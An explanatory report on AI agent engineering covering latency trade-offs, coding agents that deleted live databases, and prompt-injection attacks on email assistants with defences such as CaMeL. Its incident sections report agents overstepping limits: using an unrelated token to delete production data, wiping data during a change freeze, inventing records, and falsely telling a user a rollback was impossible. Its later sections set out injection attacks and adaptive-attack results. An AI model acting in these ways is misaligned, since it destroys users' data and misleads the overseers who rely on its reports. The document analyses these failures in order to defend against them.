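One remedy is to send a second copy of any request that hasn't been answered after, say, one second, and use whichever answer arrives first. If stalls are independent, both copies stall only once in 10,000 calls, and the share of tasks with a full five-second stall falls from 18% to 0.2%. But an overloaded provider will probably delay both copies, and the extra requests add to its load. Duplicating requests is also dangerous for payments, which may go through twice unless the payment service ignores repeats.

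### Ways to save time

Pan and colleagues found that teams commonly set a hard limit on the number of steps or model calls, usually by rule of thumb. This caps the typical wait, but the agent has to give up on any request that needs more steps than the limit allows. The customer with two orders, one to refund and one to replace, is likely to reach the limit first.

Teams can also use a smaller model. LiveKit, which sells software for voice agents, tests models in its *Benchmarks* on 100 hotel-reception scenarios, including some in which callers try to trick the agent. In August 2026 it recommended Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model with the fastest response times and a pass rate of 82%. A hotel might accept that rate for questions about breakfast but want a stronger model for billing disputes. Using both means choosing a model for each request, and that choice can be wrong.

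Running two tool calls in parallel saves time when neither needs the other's result. The refund agent can look up the order and the policy at the same time, which saves 800 milliseconds in the budget above, but it must wait for the slower lookup before paying the refund. Parallel calls that change records are riskier, because an agent that cancels an order and corrects its address at the same time may leave the order half changed.

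One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed avoids most of the model's work by using a prebuilt database of request types, each stored with the tool calls that handle it. When a request comes in, the software finds the most similar entry and uses its stored actions, which made responses orders of magnitude faster than having the model work them out. The danger is that similarly worded requests can require different actions. "Cancel my order" and "cancel my order if it hasn't shipped" would probably match the same entry. Somebody also has to notice when a shop's policy change makes stored actions out of date.

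### Starting an action before it is confirmed

An agent can also guess what it will need next and start on it early. Ye and colleagues tested this first on chess. While GPT-5 reasoned about a move, a faster version of the same model guessed three likely moves, and the system began working out a reply to each. If the real move matched a guess, the system kept that reply. If none matched, it worked out a reply as usual, so guessing never changed which moves were played. Over five runs of 30 steps, one of the three guesses was right 54.7% of the time, and the games took 19.5% less time.

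The share of time saved is much smaller than the share of right guesses because this system doesn't guess again during a step it has already started early. Right guesses can therefore speed up at most every other step. If a guess is right with probability *p* and takes no time to make, the saving over a long task approaches *p*/(1 + *p*). That is 35% for the chess experiment, and only 50% if every guess is right. In practice, guessing takes time, and starting early saves little when the next move is easy. Guessing several steps ahead can save more time, but it also produces more discarded work, which the company still pays for.

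Ye and colleagues then tried the method on τ-bench's retail tasks, where the fast model had to predict what the customer would ask next and which tool calls the answer would need. It predicted between 22% and 38% of the calls correctly. The cheaper models guessed in two or three seconds, while Ye and colleagues estimated that a customer would take about 30 seconds to type a message. Speaking the same 20 or so words would take about eight seconds, which still leaves time to guess. They infer that the agent could answer sooner in about a third of turns, but in this test they measured only the guesses, not the time saved. If an answer needs three lookups and the model has guessed only one, the customer still waits for the other two.

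Wrong guesses do no harm in chess, but a shop's agent that guesses "refund" and pays before the customer has finished speaking may have paid someone who wanted a replacement. Ye and colleagues therefore limit the method to actions that the system can undo. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) is stricter and allows early execution only for a fixed list of read-only actions. Even these need some care on the telephone, because the model may read a customer's record out to a stranger. If the agent fetches an account before the caller has proved who they are, the scaffold should keep the record from the model until the identity check succeeds.

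Voice agents can start a tool call even earlier, while the caller is still talking. The method in *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* chooses and runs a tool before speech recognition has finished. In the budget above, that could hide all 800 milliseconds of a lookup and bring the response time back to about a second. But callers change their minds mid-sentence, so a tool chosen after "cancel my order" may be wrong if the caller adds "no, just change the address". *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) tests voice agents on hesitant, self-correcting speech and times the listening, the tool use and the spoken reply separately.

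### Whether latency matters for most agents

Most of the builders in Pan and colleagues' survey did not have this problem. Of the 53 who answered a question about response times, 66% allowed minutes or longer, and 17% had not yet set a limit. Of the 27 who rated latency as an obstacle, 59.3% called it marginal, meaning slower than they would like but good enough to deploy. Only four (14.8%) called it critical, and with so few responses the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 32%.

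One reason, according to the interviews, is that 15 of the 20 agents can run without anybody waiting for them. Seven produce output that a person reviews at leisure, five work in the background, and three do both. Some collect requests and process them hourly or overnight. Teams also compared their agents with the people who used to do the work, and an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times faster than handing the task to a busy colleague. The two teams that build voice agents compare theirs with human conversation instead, and latency is their biggest problem.

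The survey may understate how much latency constrains agents in general, because its main results cover agents that reached users. A telephone agent that took ten seconds to answer would probably not have been among them. There is some evidence against this explanation, since Pan and colleagues found much the same pattern among experimental systems in the wider survey. If slowness were stopping projects before deployment, builders of prototypes should complain about it more. But companies may rule out uses for which agents are too slow before anyone builds a prototype, and then the problem would not show up in either group. Pan and colleagues suspect a general preference for building agents that work offline.

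These ratings also understate the effect of latency. Teams cap an agent's steps partly to save time. A team whose capped agent answers quickly can truthfully call latency marginal, even though the cap keeps customers from getting help with complicated requests.

Faster models have since made some of the uses that were missing in 2025 possible. 杨 (2026), in *SpaceXAI 发布 Grok Voice 3.0*, reports that the satellite internet provider Starlink answers 20,000 calls a day with a voice agent that can verify a caller's identity, diagnose faults and issue refunds. The company says that about 70% of calls need no human help, so about 6,000 a day still do. It does not say how many of the refunds were correct.

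A company can also do the slow work after the call. The shop's telephone agent could note the order number and the damage, promise an answer by text message within ten minutes, and hang up. A stronger model or an employee then has time to check the payment before it goes out. The customer doesn't get an immediate answer, and if a detail is missing, somebody has to call the customer back.

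## Agents that deleted live databases

A coding agent can work so fast that nobody has time to step in when it does something destructive. On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the company's founder, Jer Crane. No attacker was involved, and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

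### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Crane gives the fullest account of what the agent did in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post he wrote the next day. The agent was Cursor, a coding assistant, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes before customers get them. During the task it encountered a credential mismatch, meaning that some login details did not match what the system expected.

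The agent tried to fix the mismatch itself rather than report it and stop. It set out to delete a volume, a kind of virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. For that it needed an access token, a string of characters that works as a password for software, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that he did not know it could also delete data.

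The agent then sent Railway one request containing the token and the volume's identifier. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. This deleted the production database that customers were using, along with its backups.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who came to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had signed up in the previous three months were missing from the restored database, though the payment system kept billing them.

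Crane's own timeline and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* both indicate that the deletion happened on April 24. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), Crane announced on April 27 that Railway had recovered the data, apparently all of it.

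### What Railway confirmed and what it disputed

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that Railway received the request, that the token gave access to everything in the account, and that the deletion was immediate and could not be undone. Railway could see the request but not the agent's session, so his statements about the agent finding the token on Crane's machine and its reasons for the deletion presumably rely on Crane. The claims about the credential mismatch and the rules the agent ignored also rest on Crane's word.

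The two companies disagree about the backups. Crane thought they were gone, because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made them look unavailable in the dashboard, the web page where customers manage their systems, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies. The data came back, so a copy must have survived. But only Railway could restore it, and PocketOS couldn't get at it for about three days, which made it little use to a rental firm opening on Saturday morning.

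They also disagree about the token. Crane complains that every Railway token has full power over the account. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already create tokens limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment, though he admits that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. Both have a point, because the narrower tokens he describes restrict where a token works, but he mentions no limit on what it can do there. Crane needed a token that could only change domains. If those domains belonged to the production environment, a token limited to that environment could presumably still have deleted the production volume.

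Railway has since changed how its API handles deletions. The dashboard already kept a deleted volume for 48 hours so the customer could change their mind, and deletions requested through the API now get the same delay. Railway also delays deleting the backups. Crane accepted some of the blame. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) reported that he told a critic PocketOS's mistake was "having a production key on our computer".

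### Safeguards outside the model

Five ordinary safeguards would each have prevented the deletion or made it much less harmful.

| Safeguard | Effect on the PocketOS deletion | Cost or remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| A token that can only change domains | Railway refuses the request | The hosting company has to offer such tokens |
| Production credentials kept where a staging agent can't read them | The agent can't reach the live volume | Developers have to fetch production access separately |
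| Confirmation by a person through another channel | The request waits, and the person refuses it | Automated jobs that delete volumes also have to wait |
| Backups stored elsewhere that the customer can restore | PocketOS restores its records the same day | Anything newer than the last backup is lost |
| Deletion delayed by 48 hours | Crane undoes it | The service is down until he does, and somebody has to notice in time |

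None of these measures requires a better model. Railway's software would reject a deletion request made with a domain-only token, whichever model or engineer sent it.

The narrow token and the separate credentials are both examples of least privilege, and the PocketOS case shows why that rule is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs. A conventional script uses only the credentials its author gave it, but an agent that gets stuck may look for others, so its permissions include those of every credential it can read. PocketOS had assigned its agent a staging task, but a credential in a file on the same machine gave it access to the whole account. A company that wants to limit an agent therefore has to check which credentials the agent can find in the company's files, as well as which ones it has been given.

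An agent with narrow access finishes fewer tasks on its own. Without the token, the agent would have stopped at the mismatch and a developer would have had to resolve it. That would have been much better than losing the database, but a team whose agent stops several times a day will be tempted to give it a key with broad access.

Requiring users to type a volume's name before deleting it protects against a careless click, but an agent can supply the name in its next request. Crane therefore asks for confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a text message to the owner. This would be inconvenient for Railway's customers, whose automated jobs rely on the interface carrying out each request immediately. Delayed deletion is easier for them because nobody has to approve anything, and the delay matters only if the deletion was a mistake.

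A 48-hour delay can run out over a weekend. Crane noticed the loss almost at once because his customers' businesses depended on the data, but a company that is closed for the weekend might not notice a Friday afternoon deletion until Monday, when the data would already be gone. The delay also covers only the deletion of whole volumes. If an agent empties the tables inside a database, the volume stays in place and the data can be recovered only from a separate backup.

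Railway wants agents to use tools that it has designed for them. A fixed list of tools rules out only the actions that aren't on it, though Abdelwahab claims that the list on one Railway service makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. Railway's built-in assistant also works from a fixed list, and Abdelwahab writes that customers can review its destructive changes before they take effect. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the customer johanstivenrengifo reported that the assistant, when asked to analyze a connection error, deleted the database and its disk and set up an empty replacement. The disk held about 400 MB of backups of a production database. The customer didn't say whether a review step came first, and Railway has not confirmed the details.

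### Written rules and the "confession"

PocketOS had written instructions in place as a safeguard. Cursor's standing rules, as the agent later quoted them, forbade destructive commands in Git, the program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Crane had added his own safety rules for the project. Deleting a Railway volume isn't a Git command, so the quoted rule didn't strictly apply, although a sensible employee would have understood that its intent covered the deletion too. Crane concluded that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." Such a rule works only if its writer foresees the dangerous action and the model recognizes the case and complies.

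Nine months earlier, in July 2025, an agent from Replit, which sells AI software for building apps, had also wiped the data from a project by the investor Jason Lemkin during a freeze on changes. The data covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to AI Eng Simplified's *it took 9 seconds three months of data gone*. Lemkin had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to change anything. *Production Guardrails for AI*, a page by Galileo, which sells such guardrails, adds that the agent then invented 4,000 user records to fill the gap.

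These incidents show that instructing an agent not to take a destructive action does not reliably prevent it. Instructions may well make such actions rarer, and there is no reason to leave them out. But we can't tell from these incidents how much rarer, because nobody hears about the times an agent followed the rule.

Crane's post became famous for the agent's reply when he asked why it had deleted the volume. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had violated every principle it was given. This reply is poor evidence for PC Gamer's interpretation, which was that the AI knew it was breaking its guidelines and went ahead anyway. A model that has to explain a disaster produces a plausible explanation from the text in its context, which here included the record of its actions, the rules and Crane's question. It could have written the same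 reply whether it had considered the rules and dismissed them or the rules had played no part in what it did.

Crane confirms that the rules listed in the reply match Cursor's published wording and his own project's, but the claim about guessing can't be checked in this way. Replit's agent shows the risk of trusting such statements. It told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back, but the rollback worked when he tried it. If he had believed the agent, he would have given up data that he could still recover.

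An experiment would be more informative than an interview. A developer could rebuild the staging task with a disposable database, leave a token in an unrelated file, and run the agent a few hundred times while changing one thing at a time. If the agent deleted the volume less often when the volume's name included "production", confusion between the two environments would be a likely cause. Runs without the rule would show whether the rule had much effect.

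### Permissions and choices in the AWS outage

In December 2025 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a 13-hour outage after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. Kiro chose to delete the environment and rebuild it, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. It raised the question of whether to blame the agent or its permissions, because AWS treated such tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which is normally required.

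Amazon published a rebuttal saying that the outage was limited to one region of Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending, and that no customer asked about it. It attributed the outage to a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro requests authorization by default before acting.

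Several employees also told the newspaper that AI tools had caused a second disruption, and one senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon denies that a second event affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it took place elsewhere in Amazon. Neither source is ideal, since the employees are anonymous and Amazon sells Kiro.

The two accounts of the December outage hardly conflict, though, because the Financial Times describes what the agent chose to do and Amazon describes what allowed it to. Permissions limit how much damage an agent can do, while its choices affect how likely that damage is. Suppose a company runs an agent 1,000 times a year with a role that can delete a live environment, and one run in 10,000 does so. The chance of at least one deletion in a year is about 10%. A model with a tenth of that deletion rate would lower the chance to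 about 1%, but running the agent ten times as often would bring it back to about 10%. If the role can't delete the environment, the chance is zero for any model and any number of runs.

Amazon is right that a correct role would have prevented the outage, but the agent may still have made a difference. An engineer with the same role could also have deleted the environment, but perhaps very few would have done that to a live system. If Kiro does so even slightly more often than engineers with the same permissions, it raises the risk. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. Testing this would require comparing changes made with and without the agent, under the same permissions and on similar tasks, and Amazon has not given such figures.

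Giving an agent its user's permissions is also a decision about what agents should be allowed to do, even if this particular role was broader than anybody intended. An engineer's access may be reasonable because the engineer knows which systems customers depend on, but the agent may not know this. Amazon seems to partly recognise the problem, since it now requires a second engineer to review access to production. This limits what one person's tool can do and adds another person's judgement before an agent can act on the live system.

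### Live data mistaken for something disposable

Similar accidents continued after PocketOS, including with newer models. In July 2026, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found that it had emptied their home directories, which hold their personal files, on Mac and Linux computers. They were running it with the newly released GPT-5.6 in full-access mode, according to 24 Канал's *Будьте осторожны* (2026). OpenAI prepared a fix and advised users to restrict the agent's permissions in the meantime.

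Later that month a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) recounts what happened, based on the developer's Reddit post. To compare two versions of the database's structure, the agent used a tool called Prisma, which makes the comparison in a "shadow" database that it first wipes. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow. Prisma reset all 22 tables and rebuilt the database from out-of-date files. Two tables disappeared entirely because those files didn't mention them. Backups and other sources saved much of the content, but not all.

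Prisma's command was called "diff", which sounds like a harmless comparison. A filter that asks for confirmation whenever a command contains "delete" or "drop" would have let it through. Railway's 48-hour delay wouldn't have helped either, because the database stayed in place. A read-only account for the live database or a separate test database would have stopped the reset.

In September another developer reported that Anthropic's Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds (TechRadar, *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*). The agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions, which are Windows links to folders stored elsewhere. It treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files (SC Media UK, *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*). The deletion also damaged the project's version history beyond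 repair, and other developers criticized the lack of a remote copy.

This report and the Prisma one each come from a single developer on Reddit, and one of the developers has since deleted the September post, so they are weaker evidence than the PocketOS case, where the hosting company confirmed the request. In both reports, as in the PocketOS case and the AWS outage, the agent seems to have treated live data as a copy that it could delete and rebuild. Programmers routinely rebuild broken test environments, and doing so is often the quickest repair. It becomes dangerous when the agent's access to the copy also gives it access to the original. Separate credentials are a useful safeguard because they don't require the agent to know which of the two it is working on.

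### Why incident reports can't give a failure rate

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by the data-security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of runs in which such damage could have happened, and people don't usually report the runs that went well. The 188 cases would be about one in 5,300 if there were a million such runs, and one in 5.3 million if there were a billion. Accidents could continue even if newer models are more careful, because people are also using them more, often with wider permissions.

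The number of failures is also uncertain. A company that quietly restores a table from a backup has no reason to tell anyone, while a dramatic case can appear in several news reports. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists three reports under the single PocketOS incident. One of them, Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), was published before the data was recovered and describes the loss as permanent.

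News reports sometimes blame a deletion on an agent that may not have been involved. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* weeks before its premiere. The broadcaster, TV4, first denied that any agent had "acted independently". Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, noted that this wording left room for some AI involvement. Five days later, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4 had investigated and concluded that a person had deleted the season and no AI was involved. The production company's backup had failed, so its editors had to cut the whole season again from the raw footage.

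Hosting companies can measure how often agents delete live databases better than newspapers can. Railway handles every deletion request its customers' software sends, and with the 48-hour delay it can now also count how many the customers undo. But when an agent uses a token made for something else, Railway can't tell its requests from those of a person or a script, so it can't compare them. If each agent had its own token, Railway could limit what the agent may delete and count how often it tries.

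## An assistant that reads hostile text

The agents that deleted live databases did so by accident. An email assistant also has to deal with people who want it to do damage, and any of them can reach it by sending an email. Suppose an assistant can read its user's inbox and files and send messages, and the user asks it to summarize the morning's mail. If a stranger has hidden instructions in one of the emails, the assistant may follow them and, for example, send the stranger a confidential contract, possibly without the user ever finding out.

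### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of text. Developers put markers between these parts and train the model to give some parts priority over others, but this only makes the model more likely to do so. Nothing in the software stops the words of the email from affecting what the model does next.

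The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname. Programmers can prevent it by sending their own command and the typed text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, and Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model obey one category of text while safely working on another.

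Honest emails often contain instructions, so a rule to ignore all instructions in emails wouldn't solve the problem. When Bob writes "please send me the report by Friday", the user may well want the assistant to do it. Whether a sentence is an attack depends on what the user wants, which the assistant often has to guess.

Refusal is a good response to a jailbreak, in which the user tries to get a model to break its own rules, but it doesn't solve prompt injection. In prompt injection, the user's request is legitimate, and the assistant needs the rest of the hostile email to fulfil it. An assistant that stops whenever an email looks suspicious is safe, but anyone can disable it by sending such an email.

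### Private data, outside text and a way out

An attacker can steal the contract by email only because the assistant can access private data, reads text from outsiders and can send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of these three capabilities prevents the theft, as Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) shows with a hypothetical email bot.

If the bot reads only mail from trusted senders, the stranger's text never reaches the model. But the bot then can't help with a message from a new customer, and an attacker who takes over a trusted sender's account can still send it hostile text. If the bot has no access to private data, an attacker who hijacks it can't steal any, but the bot also can't look up the report that Bob wants. If the bot can write only to trusted recipients, or only after the user approves the draft, it doesn't leak the contract,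 though the stranger may still get a false statement into the morning's summary.

Developers can easily overlook a way for an assistant to leak data. Besides sending email, the assistant may be able to request web pages, and a link or image in its reply can carry data to an outside server.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their company's mail and files, had all three properties. In June 2025 security researchers at Aim Labs disclosed a flaw in it called EchoLeak. An attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve that email together with internal files and leak data from the files, without the employee clicking on anything. The attack got past a filter Microsoft had built to catch prompt injections. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no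 customers.

Some attacks on deployed assistants don't need to deceive the model. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that in July 2026 Manifold Security found a way for other browser extensions to make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read a user's Gmail. The attack worked because Claude's extension didn't check whether a click came from the user. Making the model better at resisting prompt injections would not have fixed this ordinary software fault.

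### Defences that attackers can study

Many defences try to make the model ignore injected instructions or to keep them from reaching it. Developers reword the model's own instructions, train it on examples of attacks, or add a second model as a filter. Most of these defences stopped nearly every attack in their original tests. But those tests usually relied on fixed lists of known attacks or on general-purpose attack software, and a real attacker who fails will look for a weakness in that particular defence.

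In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against that kind of opponent. They used programs that try an attack and use the result to improve the next one, and they held a competition with more than 500 human participants. Some of the defences were meant for jailbreaks. The table shows results for those meant for prompt injection.

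| Defence | Method | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the outside text | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Train the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text with a separate detector | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Run the agent again without the user's request and compare its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

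Fixed attacks had succeeded against MetaSecAlign only 2% of the time, and against the defences in the first row as little as 1%. People and the search program both attempted a selection of scenarios. The program succeeded in 69% of them, and the people, as a group, succeeded in all of them.

These rates are higher than an ordinary spammer would achieve, because Nasr and colleagues gave their programs plenty of computing power and, for the filters, let them see the detector's confidence score. They tested whether an attacker could break each defence and did not measure the cost. They also caution against using these rates to rank the defences, because the tests differed. Still, a company can't assume that attackers will make little effort, especially if a single stolen file is valuable.

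A filter strict enough to catch many of the successful attacks would also block legitimate mail, because those attacks looked like routine office messages. If a user gets 100 emails a day, a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate hides about one legitimate message daily. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Training on more attacks may not help much if the attacks are too similar. In *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two automated programs attacked the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each set of attacks and tested both copies against methods that neither had encountered. The most effective method hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's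 attacks in 19 of 40 tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11.

Across two models and two training methods, the larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of four comparisons. In two of those three, the difference was only one or two tasks out of 40, and even the third, 19 against 11, could be chance. Both collections evidently improved on the untrained agents, though the larger one didn't help more. As Zorz (2026) explains in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the researchers chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the untrained Qwen3-4B.

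He and colleagues suspect that the attack programs find a few tricks that work and reuse them in different words. Both programs have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording rather than technique. To test this, the researchers sorted each program's attacks by technique and measured how well those techniques covered attacks from another source. For both programs, this coverage stopped improving early, even though the programs kept collecting attacks.

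Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards an attack program for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, programs that rewrote their attacks about 250 times succeeded on at most 4 of the 40 tasks against each of the three models tested this way. This is much better than the results in the table, but all the attacks were automated, and Nasr and colleagues got their highest success rates from human attackers.

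### Low average rates and repeated attempts

An attacker can keep trying, like the customer who asks for a forbidden refund again and again. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is about 63%. An attacker can also send the same email to many people. If an attack works on one assistant in a thousand, sending it to 100,000 users will hijack about a hundred assistants.

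Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security. A 1% rate of random mistakes may be tolerable because they can affect anything the agent happens to be doing. But an attacker looks for an attack that falls in the 1% and then uses it repeatedly. Attackers can also practice on their own accounts with the same product, so the victim's company may never see the failed attempts.

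According to VentureBeat, the system card (safety report) that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 reported no successful prompt injections in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

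If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have reached 79% after eight attempts. The much slower rise suggests that some test scenarios were easy to break while others resisted almost every attack, much as some agents always fail on the same tasks rather than at random. Users whose tasks resemble the resistant scenarios face less risk, but nobody can tell them in advance which scenarios those are.

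Anthropic has released several stronger models since then, so these rates are out of date. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for GPT-5.6 when attacks come directly through the chat, and higher rates when they come through tools and outside content. An email assistant mostly faces attacks of the second kind.

According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Yet Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes from the same card that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. The claims probably rest on different tests. Anthropic also reports that on coding and computer-use safety tests, Mythos 5 scored above one of its earlier models and below another.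 A company choosing a model for an email assistant should look for results on email and for how often attacks succeed after many attempts, since an average over other kinds of work may have little to do with its risk.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the mail

Some researchers accept that attackers will sometimes fool the model, so they try to limit the damage. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting an assistant into two models. A "privileged" model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never reads outside text. A "quarantined" model reads outside text and has no tools. It stores what it finds in a variable, a labelled container that the privileged model can pass on without reading its contents.

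This leaves a gap, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich pointed out in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). If the quarantined model takes an email address from a hostile message, the attacker can choose the address, and the privileged model then sends the document there without having read the message. The researchers' system, CaMeL, adds a check on where each value came from.

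Suppose the user writes "send the report to the address in Bob's email". From this request alone, the privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python, roughly like this:

```
report = find_file("report")
email = get_latest_email(sender="Bob")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=report)
```

The order of steps is now fixed. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs the program one line at a time. It finds the report and labels it with its source and the people who may read it. It then fetches Bob's email and labels it as outside text.

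On the third line, the quarantined model reads the email. It has no tools, and the interpreter accepts only an answer in the form of an email address. If the email contains hidden instructions to forward the whole inbox, the quarantined model can't follow them, and the privileged model never receives them. The interpreter gives the address the same label as the email, because the address came from the email.

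Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks the company's policy for sending email. The policy might require that the report go only to people allowed to read it, at addresses the user already trusts. If the address matches Bob's in the user's contacts, the interpreter sends the report without interrupting the user. If the address is unfamiliar, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user.

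Now suppose Bob's email includes an older conversation in which one participant, an attacker, planted a false address. The quarantined model may return that address, which has the right form. Because the address came from outside text and isn't in the contacts, CaMeL prompts the user for approval. But the user is expecting an address from Bob and may well approve the false one. A looser policy that trusts any address in a known contact's mail would send the report to the attacker without asking. A stricter one that allows only saved contacts would prevent the theft, but it would also block the report when Bob really has changed his address.

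CaMeL also can't verify that the contents of an email are true. If the user asks for a summary, an attacker can still influence what the quarantined model writes. The summary might leave out an urgent warning or include a false notice that a supplier's bank details have changed, and the user could then make the payment themselves. The guarantee covers only what the assistant does with its tools, and only if the policies are right.

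CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is safe. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that an attacker may persuade a user to paste hostile text into the request, where the privileged model will read it. They also describe side channels, which are indirect signs of secret information. If a program contacts an outside server in a loop, and the number of repetitions depends on a confidential figure, whoever runs the server can count the requests and learn the figure, even though the program never sent it. Tallam and Miller suggest limiting such loops or asking for approval before they run.

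### What CaMeL costs

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 everyday tasks in areas such as office work, banking and travel, along with attacks planted in the material the agent reads. In the revised version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it. The first version reported 67%, the figure Tallam and Miller cite.

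CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) and 2.7 times as many output tokens for a typical task. If a request costs two cents with an ordinary agent, it would cost between five and six with CaMeL. The difference is negligible for one email but adds up for a company with thousands of employees. The quarantined model has the easier job, so a smaller model may be enough, which would reduce some of the cost. Willison adds that this smaller model could run on the user's own computer, so the company providing the privileged model would never see the user's mail.

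CaMeL adds more time to tasks that involve more outside text. Tallam and Miller estimate that the quarantined model would take more than ten seconds to read ten emails, based on one to two seconds per call for GPT-4, a much older model. Reading the emails in parallel would bring the wait closer to that of a single call.

Tallam and Miller, of the security company SentinelAI, propose several ways to save time and money. An assistant could store plans for common requests, and ordinary code could read documents that always have the same format. In the company's own tests, these two changes cut tokens and delay by up to half. Tallam and Miller also suggest giving the quarantined model many documents in one call, but this weakens the protection, because a hostile receipt in a batch of 100 could change the amounts the model reports for the other 99.

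Somebody also has to write a policy for every tool. A company with hundreds of tools would need hundreds of policies, and a single careless one could allow a document to leak. Willison doubts that ordinary users can manage such rules. He has worked on application security for two decades and admits that he hasn't fully worked out the permission system of Amazon's cloud. If the policies are too cautious, the assistant asks for approval so often that users start to approve everything.

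CaMeL's greatest limitation is that the privileged model must plan without reading the user's email. It can plan for "Send the report to the address in Bob's email" because the user has named the steps, but not for "Do what Bob asks in his email", because those steps depend on text it isn't allowed to read. The user can read Bob's email and make a more specific request, but then the assistant saves them less work.

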